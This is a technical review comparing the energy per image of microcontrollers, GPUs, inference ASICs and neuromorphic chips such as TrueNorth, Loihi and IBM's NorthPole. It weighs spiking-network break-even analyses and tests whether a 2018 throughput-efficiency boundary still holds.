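MLPerf Tiny tests chips that run on milliwatts, such as microcontrollers, the small processors in household appliances and sensors. In its image task, a small ResNet receives 32 × 32 pictures from CIFAR-10 one at a time and must classify 85% of them correctly. The device signals through an electrical pin when it starts and finishes, and an external monitor records these times along with the current and voltage. The computer controlling the test then calculates the energy used in between. The test circuit isolates the device from that computer, because a chip this small could otherwise draw some of its power through the data cable.

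Efficiency on the image task improved far more on small devices than on bigger machines. It rose more than 1,000-fold over the early rounds, then levelled off in the last three versions that Tschand and colleagues examined. An ordinary microcontroller executes the network instruction by instruction, but some newer devices run it on a small neural processor, which probably explains much of the improvement.

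Tschand and colleagues report that ResNet-50 on a data-centre system uses 321.7 times as much energy per picture as the small ResNet on a tiny device. If the data-centre system uses 8.7 millijoules per picture, the tiny device would need about 27 microjoules, or 1.1 nJ/bit. This estimate is uncertain because the same paper gives 20 millijoules for a much smaller network on the benchmark's reference hardware, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from very different devices.

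If the ratio is right, the tiny device uses 6.6 times less energy per bit because its task is easier. ResNet-50 performs 326 times as many MACs per picture as the small network, so both systems use almost the same energy per MAC, a little over 2 picojoules.

These figures apply only while the chip is working. Many such devices wake to process an image and then sleep, and are often active less than 5% of the time. Battery life can then depend as much on the power drawn during sleep as on the energy per image.

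### Stable and unstable rankings

Data-centre chips are faster than edge chips in every test here, although the gap varies widely. The Orin was more efficient than the A10 in both comparisons of the two. Gwennap found that it classified twice as many images per second per watt, and in the tests by Aixia and Region Halland it was 2.6 times as efficient, even though it was 13 times slower in the second comparison.

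Efficiency rankings among GPUs of different sizes are less reliable. The Orin beat the B200 by only 19% in images per joule, and capping the larger chip's power could reverse that result. Aixia and Region Halland note that small devices would look considerably better if the comparison included idle power and cooling.

Whether ASICs are now more efficient than GPUs depends on the chips and conditions compared. Qualcomm's server classified 46% more images per joule than the data-centre system in the MLPerf Power study. If that system used GPUs, the ASIC's lead was modest compared with the TPU's in 2017, but if it used ASICs, the table has no wall measurement for a data-centre GPU.

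Building a chip for inference doesn't guarantee high efficiency either. The Hailo-8L, an edge ASIC attached to a Raspberry Pi, drew the least power of any device in the Swedish tests but classified fewer than half as many images per joule as the Orin. Batching might have helped, but the best batched version identified only 46% of pictures correctly, too few for practical use. Hailo's chip requires its own file format, so the testers had to rebuild the network for it. They think further work might have improved the result.

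## Are neuromorphic chips more efficient, and at what speed?

Neuromorphic chips can use much less energy than GPUs when inputs arrive one at a time and few of the chip's neurons are active. On still photographs, though, the leading spiking chip in a 2023 comparison used more energy per image and was less accurate than an ordinary ASIC of the same 28 nm generation. IBM's NorthPole is both fast and efficient, but it doesn't use spikes and is arguably an ASIC.

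### How a spiking network computes

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. At each time step, it adds the weights of the inputs that have just sent a spike. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike and subtracts the threshold from the total. Otherwise, it sends nothing and carries the total over to the next step. In many designs, part of the total also leaks away at each step.

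Suppose a neuron has inputs A, B and C with weights 3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 4 and no leak:

| Step | Inputs that spike | Sum of weights | Total | Output | Total carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 3 | A and C | 2 | 5 | spike | 1 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 3 | – | 3 |

The three inputs could have sent 12 spikes over the four steps but sent only four. The neuron therefore needed four additions and no multiplications to take in its inputs, because a spike always counts as 1. An ordinary neuron with three inputs performs three MACs in a single pass.

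A single spike can't represent a value between 0 and 1, so spiking networks usually use rate coding, which counts spikes over several time steps. Three spikes in four steps, for example, represent 0.75. A neuron can represent T + 1 levels in T steps, so eight levels take seven steps, whereas an ordinary network can encode them in 3 bits.

In *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*, Yousefzadeh (2025) explains how digital chips carry out this scheme. Neurons share wires, so each spike travels as a small packet labelled with its source. The core that receives the packet looks up the weights connecting that source to its own neurons and adds each weight to the matching neuron's total. A core that receives no packets does nothing, so apart from leakage, the chip's energy use rises and falls with the number of spikes. Sparse activity therefore saves energy. In the brain, usually only 1% to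 10% of neurons are active at any moment.

### The break-even point

Let s be the spike rate, the share of time steps in which an average input spikes. Each connection then carries T × s spikes per image. Counting only arithmetic, the spiking network uses less energy if:

T × s × energy of an addition < energy of a MAC

By Horowitz's figures for 45 nm chips, an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ and an 8-bit multiplication 0.2 pJ, so a MAC takes as much energy as 7.7 additions. By this estimate, a spiking network with four time steps would use less energy than a conventional network even if every neuron spiked at every step. Many claims of large savings rest on estimates of this kind.

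Memory access changes the result because the chip has to read a weight for every spike. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (Ottati, Gao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a convolution with 4,608 inputs to one neuron. If every input spikes, the spiking network uses 13.1 nanojoules per time step, while the ordinary network uses 24.1 nanojoules for the whole computation. Reading data accounts for over 95% of the energy in both networks. The spiking network uses less per step mainly because it reads one bit per input, while the ordinary network reads eight.

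By these figures, the two networks break even when T × s is about 1.84. That allows a spike rate of 46% with four time steps but only 11.5% with 16. The figures assume that the ordinary chip processes every activation, including zeros. If it can skip them and half the activations are zero, the permitted spike rates are also halved. (Ottati and colleagues use 2.5 pJ to read a byte, although their source figure of 10 pJ per 64 bits implies 1.25 pJ. Correcting this would barely change the break-even point.)

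Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) add the energy of sending data between cores. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, they pair each spiking network with an ordinary one that has the same structure and enough bits per activation to represent the same number of levels. Per connection, the comparison is roughly:

spiking = T × s × (sending a spike + reading a weight + adding)

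ordinary = bits × (sending a bit) + reading a weight + share of non-zero activations × MAC

Yan and colleagues put the energy of sending a spike at 3 pJ, based on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi, because each spike needs its own packet. An ordinary network can send its activations in a steady stream, at 0.25 pJ per bit. To match five time steps, it needs 3-bit activations, which take 0.75 pJ to send. Reading a 4-bit weight and doing the arithmetic bring the total to about 0.9 pJ, judging from other break-even points in the paper. The total for a spike is about 3.2 pJ, so the two networks break even at a spike rate of 0.9 ÷ (5 × 3.2), or 5.6%. Yan and colleagues' full model gives 5.7%. With 8-bit weights, it gives 29.7% for one time step and 8.2% for three.

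They then ran VGG-16, the large CNN from the table of networks above, on CIFAR-10, measured its spike rates, and put them into the model.

| Time steps | Spike rate | Accuracy, spiking | Accuracy, ordinary | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 2.24 |

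The spiking network uses less energy than the ordinary network only with three time steps. The saving is 1%, and accuracy is 11 percentage points lower than with seven steps. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the spiking network uses 26% more energy than the ordinary one even with three steps.

These ratios depend almost entirely on the assumed energy of sending a spike. With three steps, sending spikes takes 3 × 0.055 × 3 pJ, or about 0.49 pJ per connection, and sending 2-bit activations takes 0.50 pJ, so the energy of sending alone gives the ratio of 0.99. Both figures are for neighbouring cores, and changing the distance affects both equally. If sending a spike took half as much energy, the spiking network would use clearly less energy with three or four steps and about 30% less with five, but it would still use more with seven.

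The assumption may be too harsh. Yan and colleagues count the sending energy once for every neuron that receives a spike, but a single packet can update many neurons on the same core. Yousefzadeh reports that in SENECA, a research chip, communication between cores contributed little to power use because each packet triggered so many operations. Even if sending took no energy, the two networks would still use fairly similar amounts of energy. With three steps on CIFAR-10, an average connection carries 0.16 spikes, compared with 0.12 non-zero activations in the ordinary network.

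### Replies and further tests

One reply from supporters of spiking networks, *Joint A-SNN* (2023), estimates that a spiking network uses less energy overall than an ordinary one, despite moving slightly more data. This estimate counts each ordinary activation as 32 bits, but most inference chips use 8 bits or fewer, which would considerably reduce the data an ordinary network moves.

*All in one timestep* (2025) accepts that on digital chips the energy saving comes mainly from sparse activity rather than from replacing multiplications with additions. It proposes spikes with several possible strengths, so that one time step can replace many. This removes the multiplication by T, the number of time steps, but makes the spiking network resemble an ordinary one with low-precision activations.

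Ordinary accelerators also save energy by reusing each weight they fetch. *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues that event-driven chips can't do this because spikes arrive in an unpredictable order. Yan and colleagues note that, although many chips can't, some designs hold back their spikes and process several time steps together, so they need to read each weight only once.

The achievable spike rate depends on the task. In *The Sparsity Ceiling*, Wang (2026) trained a small CNN on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and replaced its ordinary neurons with spiking ones. Training could lower the spike rate to 5% without reducing the spiking network's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 76.6%, compared with 88.1% for the ordinary version.

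Even at 5%, the spiking network performed about as many operations as the ordinary one, because it processed each picture over ten time steps and its first layer received the full picture at every step. That layer accounted for 61% of the operations. Wang's estimate of a fivefold energy saving comes entirely from assuming that an addition uses 0.9 pJ and a MAC uses 4.6 pJ. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic and leave out memory, so the saving would be much smaller on a chip that uses 8-bit numbers and has to read its weights.

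An event camera avoids the problem in the first layer. Each pixel sends data only when its brightness changes, so a still background produces almost no data, and the chip can treat the data directly as spikes. Ottati and colleagues and Wang consider such cameras a better use for spiking chips than photographs. Bose, Acharya and Basu (2020) agree, and argue in *Is my Neural Network Neuromorphic?* that a still image is a poor test because nothing in it changes over time.

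### How TrueNorth ran a CNN

TrueNorth was the most efficient chip in the 2018 survey. Esser and colleagues designed and trained CNNs to suit the chip, so that each image needed only one time step per layer instead of multiple steps.

The chip has 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a 256 × 256 grid of synapses that can connect any line to any neuron. A synapse can only be on or off, and its strength depends on the type of input line. Esser and colleagues sent each input on two lines, one with a strength of +1 and the other with −1. Switching on only the first line's synapse gives a weight of 1, switching on only the second's gives −1, and leaving both off gives 0.

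Using two lines per input limited each filter to 128 inputs. An ordinary filter often covers all the channels of the previous layer and can have thousands of inputs. Esser and colleagues therefore divided the channels into groups small enough for a core and added layers that mixed information from different groups. A TrueNorth neuron can also send spikes to only one core, so they had to duplicate neurons whose output had to reach more than one core, which used up part of the chip.

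Each neuron computes a weighted sum, applies an adjustment learned in training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and 0 otherwise. It then resets its total to zero so that one image can't affect the next. Images follow one another through the layers, and the chip finishes one per clock tick. The CIFAR-10 network has 15 layers and runs at 1,249 ticks per second, so each image takes at least 11 milliseconds to pass through, but a new result appears every 0.8 milliseconds.

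Esser and colleagues trained the networks on GPUs. The software stored a precise version of each weight and rounded it to −1, 0 or 1 whenever it ran the network, so small corrections could build up until the rounded weight changed. For larger networks, they also penalised spikes during training to save energy.

These restrictions reduced accuracy. The one-chip network classified 83.41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.73% for the best ordinary CNN trained without altered copies of the images. A network for eight chips reached 89.32%, but only in simulation. It needed 31,492 cores, 7.8 times as many as the one-chip version. If energy rose in proportion, it would use about 52 nJ/bit, up from 6.7 for one chip, without counting the links between chips. That is slightly more than the Tegra X1 used for AlexNet in the 2018 survey, so a large part of TrueNorth's efficiency on CIFAR-10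 depended on accepting lower accuracy.

Esser and colleagues measured speed on one board and power on another, because the faster board had no power sensors. In the power figure, they included only the share of the chip's idle power that belonged to the cores in use. This made almost no difference for CIFAR-10, since the network used 4,042 of the 4,096 cores. But a network that detected speech used only 423 cores, so its power figure included about a tenth of the chip's idle power. A real device running only that network would have to power the whole chip.

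They also left out the sensor, off-chip communication and the energy needed to turn colour images into spikes. That conversion is part of the classification, because the network's first layer applies learned filters to the 8-bit pixels to produce the binary channels that enter the chip. The power figures for the GPUs in the survey include the equivalent work.

### Spiking chips against ordinary accelerators

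Ottati and colleagues compared published chips on ImageNet, a much harder test than CIFAR-10. The three chips below are all from the 28 nm generation. The energy per bit is based on an assumed image size of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Chip | Type | Network | Accuracy | Images/s | Energy per image (mJ) | nJ/bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNPU | Spiking | ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 245 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mo and colleagues' chip | Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 120 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
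| C-DNN | Mixed | ResNet-50 | 77.1% | 123 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

SNPU was the most efficient fully spiking chip for ImageNet in the paper's comparison. It still used almost twice as much energy per image as the ordinary chip, even though it ran a smaller and less accurate network. It needs 16 time steps per image and performs 4.6 times as many operations. The gap may be larger, because the paper's text gives 0.46 millijoules for the ordinary chip, while the table gives 1.1. The table's figure matches the chip's listed power and speed.

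C-DNN runs some layers as spiking layers and the rest as ordinary ones. It used a quarter of the energy of the ordinary chip at similar accuracy, which is the best evidence here that spikes can save energy on photographs. The result doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the spikes, because the two chips differ in other ways.

All three chips are much slower than a GPU. SNPU takes in about 300 million bits per second, ten times as many as TrueNorth but less than 1% of the B200's rate on ResNet-50. The work could be split across many chips without raising the energy per image, but matching one B200 would take more than 130 SNPUs.

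Ordinary chips also led in Ottati and colleagues' comparison of speech detectors, even though sound should suit spiking chips better because it changes over time. Of two 180 nm chips, the ordinary one used 2.3 nanojoules per decision and was 90% accurate, while the spiking one used 10 nanojoules and was 85% accurate.

### Three to a hundred times less energy than a GPU?

Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024). They review six published comparisons and conclude that neuromorphic chips use 3 to 100 times less energy per inference than conventional hardware at batch size 1. In the table, a speed above 1 means the neuromorphic chip was faster.

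| Chip | Task | Compared with | GPU energy ÷ chip energy | Relative speed | Quality, chip vs GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjic | Image classification | V100 | 39 | 76 | 70.8% correct; GPU not given |
| Loihi | Image segmentation | RTX 2080 | 3.0 | 0.011 | 92.1% vs 95.0% of pixels correct |
| Loihi | Gesture recognition | Jetson Nano | 29 | 0.89 | 96.0% vs 95.4% correct |
| Loihi | Time-series classification | RTX 2070 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 16 of 17 tasks each |
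| Loihi 2 | Video for driving | Jetson Orin Nano | 150 | 2.8 | Error of 0.035 vs 0.025 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Language modelling | A100 | 18 | 0.12 | Equal |

The only image-classification result is for Tianjic, a Tsinghua University chip that can run both spiking and non-spiking networks. It ran VGG-16 on ImageNet as an ordinary, non-spiking CNN. The result must be for multiple chips, since VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and a single Tianjic has only 10 million synapses.

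Loihi 2 had the largest saving, 150-fold, plausibly because its network used sigma-delta neurons, which send a message only when their value changes. Successive video frames are often similar, so most neurons have little to send. But the network's error was 40% higher than the GPU's, which makes the saving less impressive. SpiNNaker2 matched the A100's quality on language but took more than eight times as long. The review includes no image result for SpiNNaker2.

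The reference GPUs were respectable for their time, but the batch size put them at a disadvantage. If batching helped them as much as it helped the Titan X, whose energy per image fell by a factor of 5.7, SpiNNaker2's lead would shrink from a factor of 18 to about 3, Tianjic's would shrink from 39 to about 7, and the two smallest leads in the table would reverse. Vogginger and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks with larger batches, because a neuromorphic chip's energy per input stays the same.

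The comparisons with small Jetson boards are more convincing, since those boards suit single inputs better. Batch size 1 is also the right test for a camera or a robot that has to respond at once. But none of the six comparisons uses an ordinary inference ASIC, which a designer would probably choose if energy mattered most. Vogginger and colleagues themselves say that neuromorphic chips should always be compared with such accelerators.

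Speck, a chip from SynSense, combines an event camera with 320,000 spiking neurons and can recognise gestures or detect falls using less than a milliwatt. Akida, a commercial chip from BrainChip, turns its input into events and is available on a card for ordinary servers. Both are harder to judge because Vogginger and colleagues found no public results for either company's chips that met their criteria, which excluded simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Speck's low power suits an always-on sensor, but calculating an energy per bit to compare with other chips would require its accuracy and speed on a shared task.

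Neuromorphic chips also differ from one another. Yousefzadeh lists results for a small fully connected network on three of them. Loihi took 3.4 milliseconds and used 372 microjoules per inference, an early version of SENECA took 7 milliseconds and used 34 microjoules, and SpiNNaker2 took 1 millisecond and used 7.1 microjoules. Loihi therefore used about 52 times as much energy as SpiNNaker2, a larger difference than most of those between neuromorphic chips and GPUs in the review.

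Vogginger and colleagues recommend that developers submit results to MLPerf and to NeuroBench, a benchmark for neuromorphic computing. Bose and colleagues had earlier proposed that a good test for spiking networks should have a signal that naturally changes over time, a need for quick responses and frequent adaptation, and a tight power limit. Their example is a brain implant that turns neural signals into movements of a wheelchair or cursor. Such tests would be fairer to spiking chips than ImageNet, but they wouldn't show whether a neuromorphic chip should replace a GPU that classifies photographs.

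### NorthPole

NorthPole, which IBM presented in 2023 as TrueNorth's successor, stores an entire network on the chip and has no off-chip memory. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory and arithmetic units, and 224 megabytes of memory in total. According to Akopyan (2024), in the talk *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, 192 megabytes of this are in the cores and 32 are in a buffer for input and output. A host computer writes an image into the buffer, starts the network and reads the result.

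NorthPole's cores don't use spikes. They multiply ordinary matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers in an order that software fixes in advance. The chip never has to predict the next instruction or wait for data from outside. Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* describes four communication networks on the chip, two that carry activations and partial sums between cores and two that deliver weights and instructions, so the chip needs to store each weight only once, even when many cores use it.

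IBM's researchers compared NorthPole with a GPU of the same 12 nm generation on ResNet-50. In *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (*Science*, 2023), they report that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule and 5 times as many per second per transistor, with 22 times lower latency. The Next Platform identifies the GPU as NVIDIA's V100, which has 21.1 billion transistors to NorthPole's 22 billion. Neural Loop also gives the paper's figures for newer GPUs. The energy per bit below is calculated from the speed and power.

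| Chip | Process | Power (W) | Images/s | Images per joule | nJ/bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 400 | 30,814 | 80 | 10.8 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 700 | 81,292 | 116 | 7.2 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 74 | 42,460 | 571 | 1.4 |

NorthPole is about five times as efficient as the H100, although its transistors are several generations older. It still reaches about half the H100's speed, so its efficiency doesn't come from running slowly. Per billion transistors, NorthPole classifies about 1,900 images per second, while the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, classifies about 1,000. NorthPole also takes in nearly 1,700 times as many bits per second as TrueNorth does on CIFAR-10 and uses less than a quarter of the energy per bit, while running a far more demanding network.

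The GPUs' power figures, 400 and 700 watts, match the two chips' rated limits, so they probably weren't measured. The H100 drew 579 watts in Swedish tests by Aixia and Region Halland. If it drew the same in IBM's comparison, NorthPole's lead would shrink from about five times to about four times. However, the speed IBM used for the H100 favors the GPU, since 81,292 images per second is three times what it achieved in the Swedish tests.

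NorthPole's lead shrinks further, to 1.8-fold, when it is compared with another ASIC, Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, which classified 317 images per joule in MLPerf, based on its rated power. Neither chip's figure includes the host computer. Qualcomm's chip uses a newer 7 nm process, which makes NorthPole's lead more impressive, but most of the 25-fold advantage over the V100 isn't unique to IBM's design.

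NorthPole depends on low precision for much of its speed. Each core performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle with 8-bit numbers, twice as many with 4-bit numbers and four times as many with 2-bit numbers. At 400 MHz, the whole chip can perform 210 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Classifying 42,460 images per second with ResNet-50 takes about 330 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. If IBM counts operations the same way, many layers must have run at fewer than 8 bits. Akopyan and colleagues used a mixture of 2, 4 and 8 bits for ResNet-50 on a later board. They report no loss of accuracy after retraining the network for those precisions, a step that GPU users can often skip.

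On-chip memory limits the size of the network that one chip can run. ResNet-50 fits easily at 8 bits per weight. At the same precision, VGG-16 needs about 138 megabytes for its weights, plus space for activations. Akopyan's list of networks that NorthPole can support includes VGG-16 at 4 and 2 bits but not at 8, and some larger language networks only at 2 bits. A bigger network has to be divided among several chips, which pass activations to each other through the server. A GPU can run the same network on one card by fetching weights from its off-chip memory, which uses extra energy.

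### Neuromorphic chip or ASIC?

NorthPole's designers say they modeled its low precision, distributed memory and communication networks on the brain. But The Next Platform thinks the chip owes more to AI accelerators such as Graphcore's than to TrueNorth, because its cores don't imitate neurons or synapses. Neural Loop calls NorthPole an ASIC and points out that engineers were running neural networks with 8-bit integers years earlier without mentioning biology. Neural Loop does give the brain some credit for the idea of spreading memory among the cores.

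The usual definitions don't settle which chips count as neuromorphic. Vogginger and colleagues define neuromorphic hardware as spike-based or event-based and exclude specialised digital accelerators, yet they list NorthPole as neuromorphic. Bose and colleagues found the term used for analogue computing, for low-precision digital computing with memory close to the arithmetic, and for spiking networks. They suggest reserving it for chips that use analogue circuits, spikes or 1-bit networks, and calling digital chips that use multi-bit numbers machine-learning accelerators. Under their proposal, TrueNorth would be neuromorphic and NorthPole would be a machine-learning accelerator.

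In an efficiency comparison, a chip's label matters less than the design feature being tested. NorthPole is good evidence that keeping weights beside the arithmetic units saves energy, and that a chip can do this at high speed, but it is not evidence about spikes. Classifying NorthPole as neuromorphic rather than as an ASIC would make its lead over the A100 the second neuromorphic result above to beat a GPU on ImageNet in both speed and efficiency. The other is Tianjic's, against a V100 that processed one image at a time. The A100 could probably match NorthPole's speed only with large batches. However, classifying NorthPole this way would mean that several chips their makers sell simply as AI accelerators also count as neuromorphic.

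Bose and colleagues' survey of chips from 2017 to 2019 also suggests that memory placement and precision matter more than spikes. They estimate that low-precision digital designs with memory close to the arithmetic were about 500 times as efficient as the limit for conventional processors. Analogue circuits improved efficiency by roughly another factor of ten, though mostly in much smaller chips. Only five of the papers describing these chips used the word "neuromorphic".

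## Does the 2018 boundary hold?

The boundary doesn't hold. One of the GPUs in the survey exceeded it 48-fold when processing images in batches, and IBM's NorthPole exceeds it about 15,000-fold. Newer chips also exceed it when processing one image at a time, though by much less.

### The energy-delay product

The throughput-efficiency product is the inverse of a quantity that chip designers have used since the 1990s. Time per bit is 1 ÷ throughput and energy per bit is 1 ÷ efficiency, so:

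energy per bit × time per bit = 1 ÷ (throughput × efficiency)

The energy-delay product is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes, and lower is better. In 1994, Horowitz and colleagues used an energy-delay metric to compare low-power design techniques. Gonzalez and Horowitz chose the product to compare whole processors in *Energy dissipation in general purpose microprocessors* (1996), because a processor's energy use depends on its performance.

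An upper limit K on the throughput-efficiency product therefore sets a lower limit on the energy-delay product. The 3.8-kilowatt estimate implies a K of 2.35 × 10¹⁵ bit²/(J·s), and this section uses that value as the boundary.

For a single chip, transistor physics does produce something like the boundary. Switching energy grows with V², and delay is proportional to V ÷ (V − Vt)², where V is the supply voltage and Vt the threshold voltage. Hence:

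energy-delay product ∝ V³ ÷ (V − Vt)²

The product of energy per operation and delay is lowest when the supply voltage is three times the threshold voltage. Between two and five times the threshold, a chip's speed changes more than sixfold, but the product stays within 19% of its minimum. In that range, speed and efficiency therefore trade off roughly one for one, as they do along the boundary.

However, physics doesn't give every chip the same product. Suppose a chip needs N transistor switches per input bit and performs M of them at once. If one switch takes energy e and time t, each bit takes energy N × e and time N × t ÷ M:

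energy-delay product = (N² ÷ M) × e × t

Only e and t are properties of the transistor. N depends on the network, the precision and the overhead of instructions and data movement, while M depends on the chip's size and how busy it is. For the 15 nm generation, Nikonov and Young estimate that a switch uses 39 attojoules and takes half a picosecond. The boundary's energy-delay product is about 20 trillion times the product of those two figures, so designers have plenty of room to change N and M.

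Even e and t can vary within CMOS. In *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997) found that lowering the supply and threshold voltages is generally advantageous, and that efficiency is best at supply voltages below 0.5 volts.

### Adding chips

Suppose n identical chips share a stream of images, each with throughput T and power P. Together they have n times the throughput and n times the power, so their energy per bit is the same as one chip's. Their throughput-efficiency product is:

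(n × T)² ÷ (n × P) = n × T² ÷ P

The product grows with the number of chips, so a limit on it could hold for one chip but not for a system, which can exceed the limit by adding chips.

Yi and colleagues estimate that the 1080p video would need a 3.8-kilowatt GPU. At the survey's own unbatched speeds, 29 Tegra X1 chips could process its 2.99 billion bits per second on about 150 watts. About 98 TrueNorth chips could do so on 20 watts, not counting communication.

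The Tegra X1 figure is more useful because it includes memory and the chips would run the same network as the Titan X. The TrueNorth figure leaves out the circuit boards and the conversion of pixels into spikes. The TrueNorth chips would also process the video as tiles of 32 × 32 pixels and sort them into ten classes, a much easier task.

Communication should take little energy in this example, because each chip runs the whole network and receives only its own pictures. Even if delivering a bit took as much energy as reading it from off-chip DRAM, about 6.6 picojoules, delivering the whole video would take only 0.02 watts. Communication takes more energy when one large network is split across many chips. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, warns that spreading language models over many machines raises concerns about latency, energy use and overall efficiency.

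Parallel hardware can save energy if each unit runs more slowly. According to *VLSI Systems for signal processing and Communications* (2021), a standard design choice is to divide the work among several branches, slow the clock and adjust the supply voltage. For example, two of NVIDIA's 5 nm test chips running at half their top clock speed would match the throughput of one at full speed and use about half the switching energy.

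### Single chips beyond the boundary

Yi and colleagues may have meant the boundary to apply only to single chips, so the table gives each chip's throughput-efficiency product as a multiple of K. The Cloud AI 100 figure uses one card's share of an eight-card server's speed and wall power.

| Chip | Network | Gbit/s | Power (W) | Multiple of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i7 6700K (CPU) | CaffeNet, batch of 48 | 0.38 | 62.5 | 1.0 |
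| Xeon E5-2698 v3 (CPU) | CaffeNet, batch of 48 | 0.75 | 149 | 1.6 |
| Hailo-8L (ASIC) | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Tegra X1 (GPU), 16-bit | AlexNet, batch of 128 | 0.41 | 5.7 | 12 |
| Titan X (GPU) | AlexNet, batch of 128 | 5.1 | 227 | 48 |
| SNPU (neuromorphic) | ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 75 |
| B200 (GPU) | ResNet-50, batched | 39.7 | 707 | 950 |
| Cloud AI 100 (ASIC) | ResNet-50, batched | 17.6 | 87 | 1,500 |
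| NorthPole | ResNet-50, batch of 32 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 15,000 |

The first two GPU results come from the same NVIDIA paper as the survey's GPU data, so the evidence against a general limit was available in 2015. Batching also brought the Core i7 up to the boundary and the Xeon past it, although without batching both CPUs had less than a tenth of K.

NorthPole takes in about 49 Gbit/s at 1.4 nJ/bit. Akopyan and colleagues also used it to locate buildings, vehicles and boats in overhead images of 1,280 × 1,280 pixels. The board processed 225 images per second, or 8.8 Gbit/s, which is nearly three times the bit rate of the 1080p video. It drew 70.7 watts, less than a fiftieth of the predicted 3.8 kilowatts.

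The conclusion holds even with a higher boundary. Using TrueNorth's result on house-number digits would raise K to 15 × 10¹⁵, but the batched Titan X would still reach 7.5 times that value and NorthPole about 2,400 times. The table also understates the newer chips' progress, because ResNet-50 needs several times as much arithmetic per input bit as AlexNet.

### One image at a time

Yi and colleagues had a good reason to use unbatched results. Delay can also mean the wait for a result, which batching lengthens even as it reduces the average time per bit. With batches of 128, the Titan X used 5.7 times less energy per image, but each batch took 16 times as long as a single image. If delay means this wait, batching made the Titan X's energy-delay product 2.8 times worse. Adding chips doesn't shorten the wait for a single image either.

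The boundary might therefore still describe chips that process one image at a time. Few newer chips have published results for this case, and none of the three below matches it exactly.

| Hardware | Test | Gbit/s | Power (W) | Multiple of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100, eight-card server | ResNet-50, one image | about 3.0 | about 425, wall | about 9 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | ResNet-50, one image | 1.9 | 60, rated | 24 |
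| NorthPole board | YOLOv4, two images | 9.5 | 73.5, board | about 530 |

The first two figures are probably low because most of the server's cards were idle and the Orin may have drawn less than its rated power. NorthPole's result is for a network that locates objects, run in batches of two, so it is only close to an unbatched test. All three results are still beyond the boundary.

The boundary was roughly right for unbatched chips in 2015 and 2016. The two GPUs were close to K, and TrueNorth exceeded it by a factor of two, or by a factor of six on the digits.

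### Allowing for size and manufacturing generation

A large chip resembles several small ones on one piece of silicon, so part of its higher throughput-efficiency product may reflect its size. The Titan X has 12 times as many arithmetic cores as the Tegra X1. With batches of 128 and 32-bit arithmetic on both, the Titan X's product was 11 times as high, close to what 12 copies of the Tegra X1 would give. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because the two chips ran at different clock speeds and used different convolution methods. With single images, the Titan X's product was only 2.5 times as high because it had too little work to keep its cores busy.

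Size also explains much of the Orin's lead with single images. Twelve Tegra X1 chips would draw about as much power as the Orin's rated limit, and their combined product would be 11 times K. The Orin's product is 24 times K, only 2.2 times as high. However, ResNet-50 needs seven times as many MACs per bit as AlexNet by the survey's way of counting, and this factor enters the product twice. Measured in MACs instead of bits, the Orin's product is therefore about 100 times that of the twelve older chips. Its 8-bit arithmetic and newer manufacturing process must account for some of that lead.

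NVIDIA's V100 belongs to the same manufacturing generation as NorthPole and has nearly as many transistors, so neither size nor generation can explain NorthPole's result. In IBM's comparison, NorthPole processes 25 times as many images per joule and is five times as fast per transistor, which makes its throughput-efficiency product about 130 times as high. If transistor physics set the limit and both chips were close to it, their products should have been similar. NorthPole's low-precision arithmetic probably accounts for part of the gap, but precision is also a design choice.

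An older pair of chips gives a similar result. Nikonov and Young list Eyeriss at 12.25 square millimetres in a 65 nm process and TrueNorth at 430 square millimetres in a 28 nm process. On AlexNet's convolutional layers, Eyeriss reached 2.8 times K, so its product per square millimetre was about 50 times TrueNorth's on CIFAR-10, even though Eyeriss has larger transistors. The comparison somewhat favours Eyeriss, because its result excludes DRAM and the fully connected layers and comes from batches of four images.

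### How energy per bit changes with speed

The boundary also predicts that ten times the throughput requires ten times the energy per bit, which is a slope of 1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. Raising the voltage far above the threshold gives a slope of about 2, and adding identical chips gives a slope of 0. The table compares these values with results from earlier sections.

| Change | Throughput | Energy per bit | Slope |
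|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the power cap from a B200 | × 1.14 | × 1.28 | 1.9 |
| Removing the power cap from an H100 | × 1.28 | × 1.51 | 1.7 |
| Raising NVIDIA's 5 nm test chip from 0.46 to 1.05 V | × 11.6 | × 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Raising NorthPole from 25 to 65.9 W | × 3.6 | × 0.73 | −0.2 |
| Tegra X1 to Titan X, single images, 16-bit against 32-bit | × 6.0 | × 5.3 | 0.93 |
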